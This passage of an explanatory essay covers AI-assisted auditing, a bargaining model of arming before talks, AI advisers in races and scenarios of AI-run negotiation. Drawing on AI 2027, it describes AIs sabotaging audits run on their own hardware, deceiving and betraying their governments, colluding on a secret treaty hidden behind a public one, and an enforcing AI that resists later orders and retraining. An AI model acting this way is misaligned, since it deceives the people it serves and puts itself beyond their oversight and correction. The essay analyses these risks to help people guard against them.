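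Forethought thinks this technology will be difficult to build because its most useful versions must be very reliable. A cheat could feed the auditor forged records, perhaps written by another AI, so Forethought suggests starting with prototypes that try to detect whether their surroundings are real. Early versions could check that a party to a lawsuit withheld only documents it was entitled to withhold, or that a firm is financially sound. The most ambitious versions would let both parties verify that the hardware runs the agreed software and can't leak anything, and might send robot inspectors to visit offices and interview employees. Forethought doubts that commercial demand alone will pay for this, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the agreement.

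*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, shows how an audit could fail even when both sides take part. American diplomats suspect that China's most advanced AI is deceiving its own government, and they offer a set of tests that China can run in its own data centres. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and the AI passes. The Americans then ask whether the AI sabotaged the tests, since it has long been in charge of security in those data centres. A real auditor's report would also be worth little if the system being examined controlled the computers on which the audit ran.

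### Arming before the talks

A good way of settling disputes can also change what rivals do before a dispute begins. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a model much like the one Hörner and colleagues used for confidential mediators, except that each country first decides in secret whether to pay to become strong.

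In the earlier example, two countries dispute something worth 100, war reduces its value to 70, and a strong country always beats a weak one. The table shows the model's predictions if arming costs 12, including one of the several possible equilibria for direct talks.

| How the countries handle disputes | Chance that each country arms | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No talks | 53% | 28% |
| Direct talks | 56% | 30% |
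| Confidential mediator | 45% | 15% |

Direct talks make war less likely between any two countries whose strength is already fixed, because they sometimes let two strong countries settle. But the danger of meeting another strong country is what mainly discourages countries from arming. When talks reduce that danger, more countries arm, and in this model war becomes more common overall. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that this happens whenever talks improve the chances of peace in a given dispute, as long as arming is neither too cheap nor too expensive and war is not too destructive.

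A confidential mediator avoids this effect. Its proposals give a strong country no more on average than it would get by fighting, so mediation does not increase the reward for arming. A weak country does better than it would without mediation. Meirowitz and colleagues also prove that an institution set up to discourage arming could do no better, unless it had outside money or information.

These results hold only if the mediator can commit to walking away, although a small chance that the parties will return to negotiations does not overturn them. They also depend on the parties telling the mediator the truth and accepting its proposals. When Casella and colleagues tested this kind of mediator in the laboratory, too few players told the truth or accepted its proposals, and peace was no more common than with direct talks. In the example, direct talks also raise the chance of war by only about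 two percentage points.

The results still give a reason to care how AI helps rivals. AI companies or states that expect their delegates to settle any dispute quickly may race harder beforehand to strengthen their position in the talks, especially if the delegates talk to each other directly. A confidential mediator would be less likely to encourage such racing. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether better inspection would lead countries to arm more or less.

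### Could good advice end the race?

The optimistic case is that every leader in a race between advanced AIs will have an excellent adviser. If racing is likely to end in disaster and a cooperative plan would avoid it, each adviser will probably point this out.

This would help most when rivals are racing because of a mistake. In the earlier example of two companies, each earned 3 if both slowed down, while a company that sped up alone earned 5. Suppose an adviser shows its company that speeding up alone has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, which would leave it with nothing. Speeding up alone is then worth only 2.5, so the company does better to slow down if its rival does. Each company would still speed up if it expected the other to. But if both companies' leaders were convinced of the risk, an agreement to slow down could hold without enforcement as long as each company trusted the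 other to keep it, and building that trust is an easier problem than enforcement.

But if the risk were 10%, speeding up alone would be worth 4.5, and an honest adviser would have to say that racing is the better choice. A leader who is ahead may also ignore advice to make a deal. In *AI 2027*, an honest American adviser offers the president three options: hold back and fall behind China, race hard at the risk of nuclear war, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. The president chooses to race, hoping to make a deal later if war breaks out. In the other ending, China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and the Americans refuse because they think they are winning.

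Christiano was also hopeful. His best guess, which he did not consider very likely, was that AIs would quickly agree to protect people who want time to think. He estimated that delaying space settlement by a year would lose only about a billionth of the total value, and he expected AIs to think fast enough to bargain at length before anyone left the solar system. He worried more about destructive technologies that would require strong coordination long before then.

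Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, describes a much worse outcome. He assumes developers succeed in making AIs that follow their owners' orders. He doubts the first owner would stop others from building such AIs, because the sabotage needed might fail or lead to nuclear war. More and more governments and companies would then own AIs that can improve themselves. Eventually one owner could order its AI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and develop weapons that nobody else can resist. If the first to attack wins, each owner has a reason to attack before another does, and the danger grows with the number of owners.

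The AIs in this scenario are perfectly loyal to their owners, but this doesn't help because the owners face a one-time prisoner's dilemma. Fearon showed that when striking first gives an advantage, there may be no deal that both sides prefer to war, so even a perfect mediator might not find one.

Critics of the scenario argued that if a first attack can defeat everyone, the first owner could have used one to stop the others, and if it can't, attacking is less tempting. A possible reply is that stopping the others might kill many people, so a cautious owner puts it off while the danger grows. Other critics doubted that attackers would have such an advantage outside biology. Herd himself pointed out that the countries with nuclear weapons have so far avoided nuclear war, but there are only nine of them. He thinks a handful of governments could keep a similar peace for a while, but not indefinitely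 unless their AIs invent ways to cooperate that no human has thought of. He hopes the first leaders to talk with such an AI will be alarmed enough to agree on a worldwide halt and share the benefits.

### When the negotiators write the treaty for themselves

The negotiating AIs may find a deal that serves them better than it serves the people they represent. Both endings of *AI 2027* include a treaty of this kind. In the ending where the Americans slow down, their AI is loyal but China's is not. China's AI secretly admits this to the American AI and offers to betray its government. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to their sides' relative power, and China's AI agrees to help overthrow the Chinese government in return for a slightly larger share. They then write a public treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want.

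A new AI enforces the treaty, and both countries replace their computer chips with ones that can run only this AI. They do this in stages so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. Inspectors can check that the chips are in place and so confirm that both countries are following the public treaty, but that treaty hides the real one. In the other ending, both AIs are disloyal. They agree to build a successor that supposedly wants both countries to flourish, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

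In these stories the AIs reach agreement easily, partly because they don't care about the people they represent and so can accept terms that a loyal delegate would refuse. Strong enforcement makes this disloyalty more dangerous, because by the time those people discover the real terms, they may be unable to undo them.

The American AI accurately reports the secret talks to its own government, but the Americans have little reason to warn China. When they had earlier told Chinese officials that China's AI was probably deceiving them, the officials suspected a trick. Rivals could reduce this danger by having AIs from suppliers that had no part in the negotiations check the treaty and its enforcement software. This would help only if those AIs did not share the negotiators' aims.

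Even loyal AIs could make a harmful treaty if people committed themselves too early. Christiano worried that people might lock in their mistakes, and he thought that a world democracy, like a dictatorship, might do this. A treaty to end a race is a likely place for this to happen, because frightened leaders would be signing quickly and the treaty must bind them firmly to work. In *AI 2027*, the AI that enforces the treaty gives the treaty priority over any later orders and any attempt to retrain the AI.

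Christiano thought it was hard to understand the distant future well enough to settle its terms directly. Rivals could instead agree on a process for making later decisions, with room to respond to surprises. They could also agree to a pause that ends on a fixed date unless both renew it. A bad clause would then do less lasting damage, but each rival would have a reason to secretly prepare for the pause to end.
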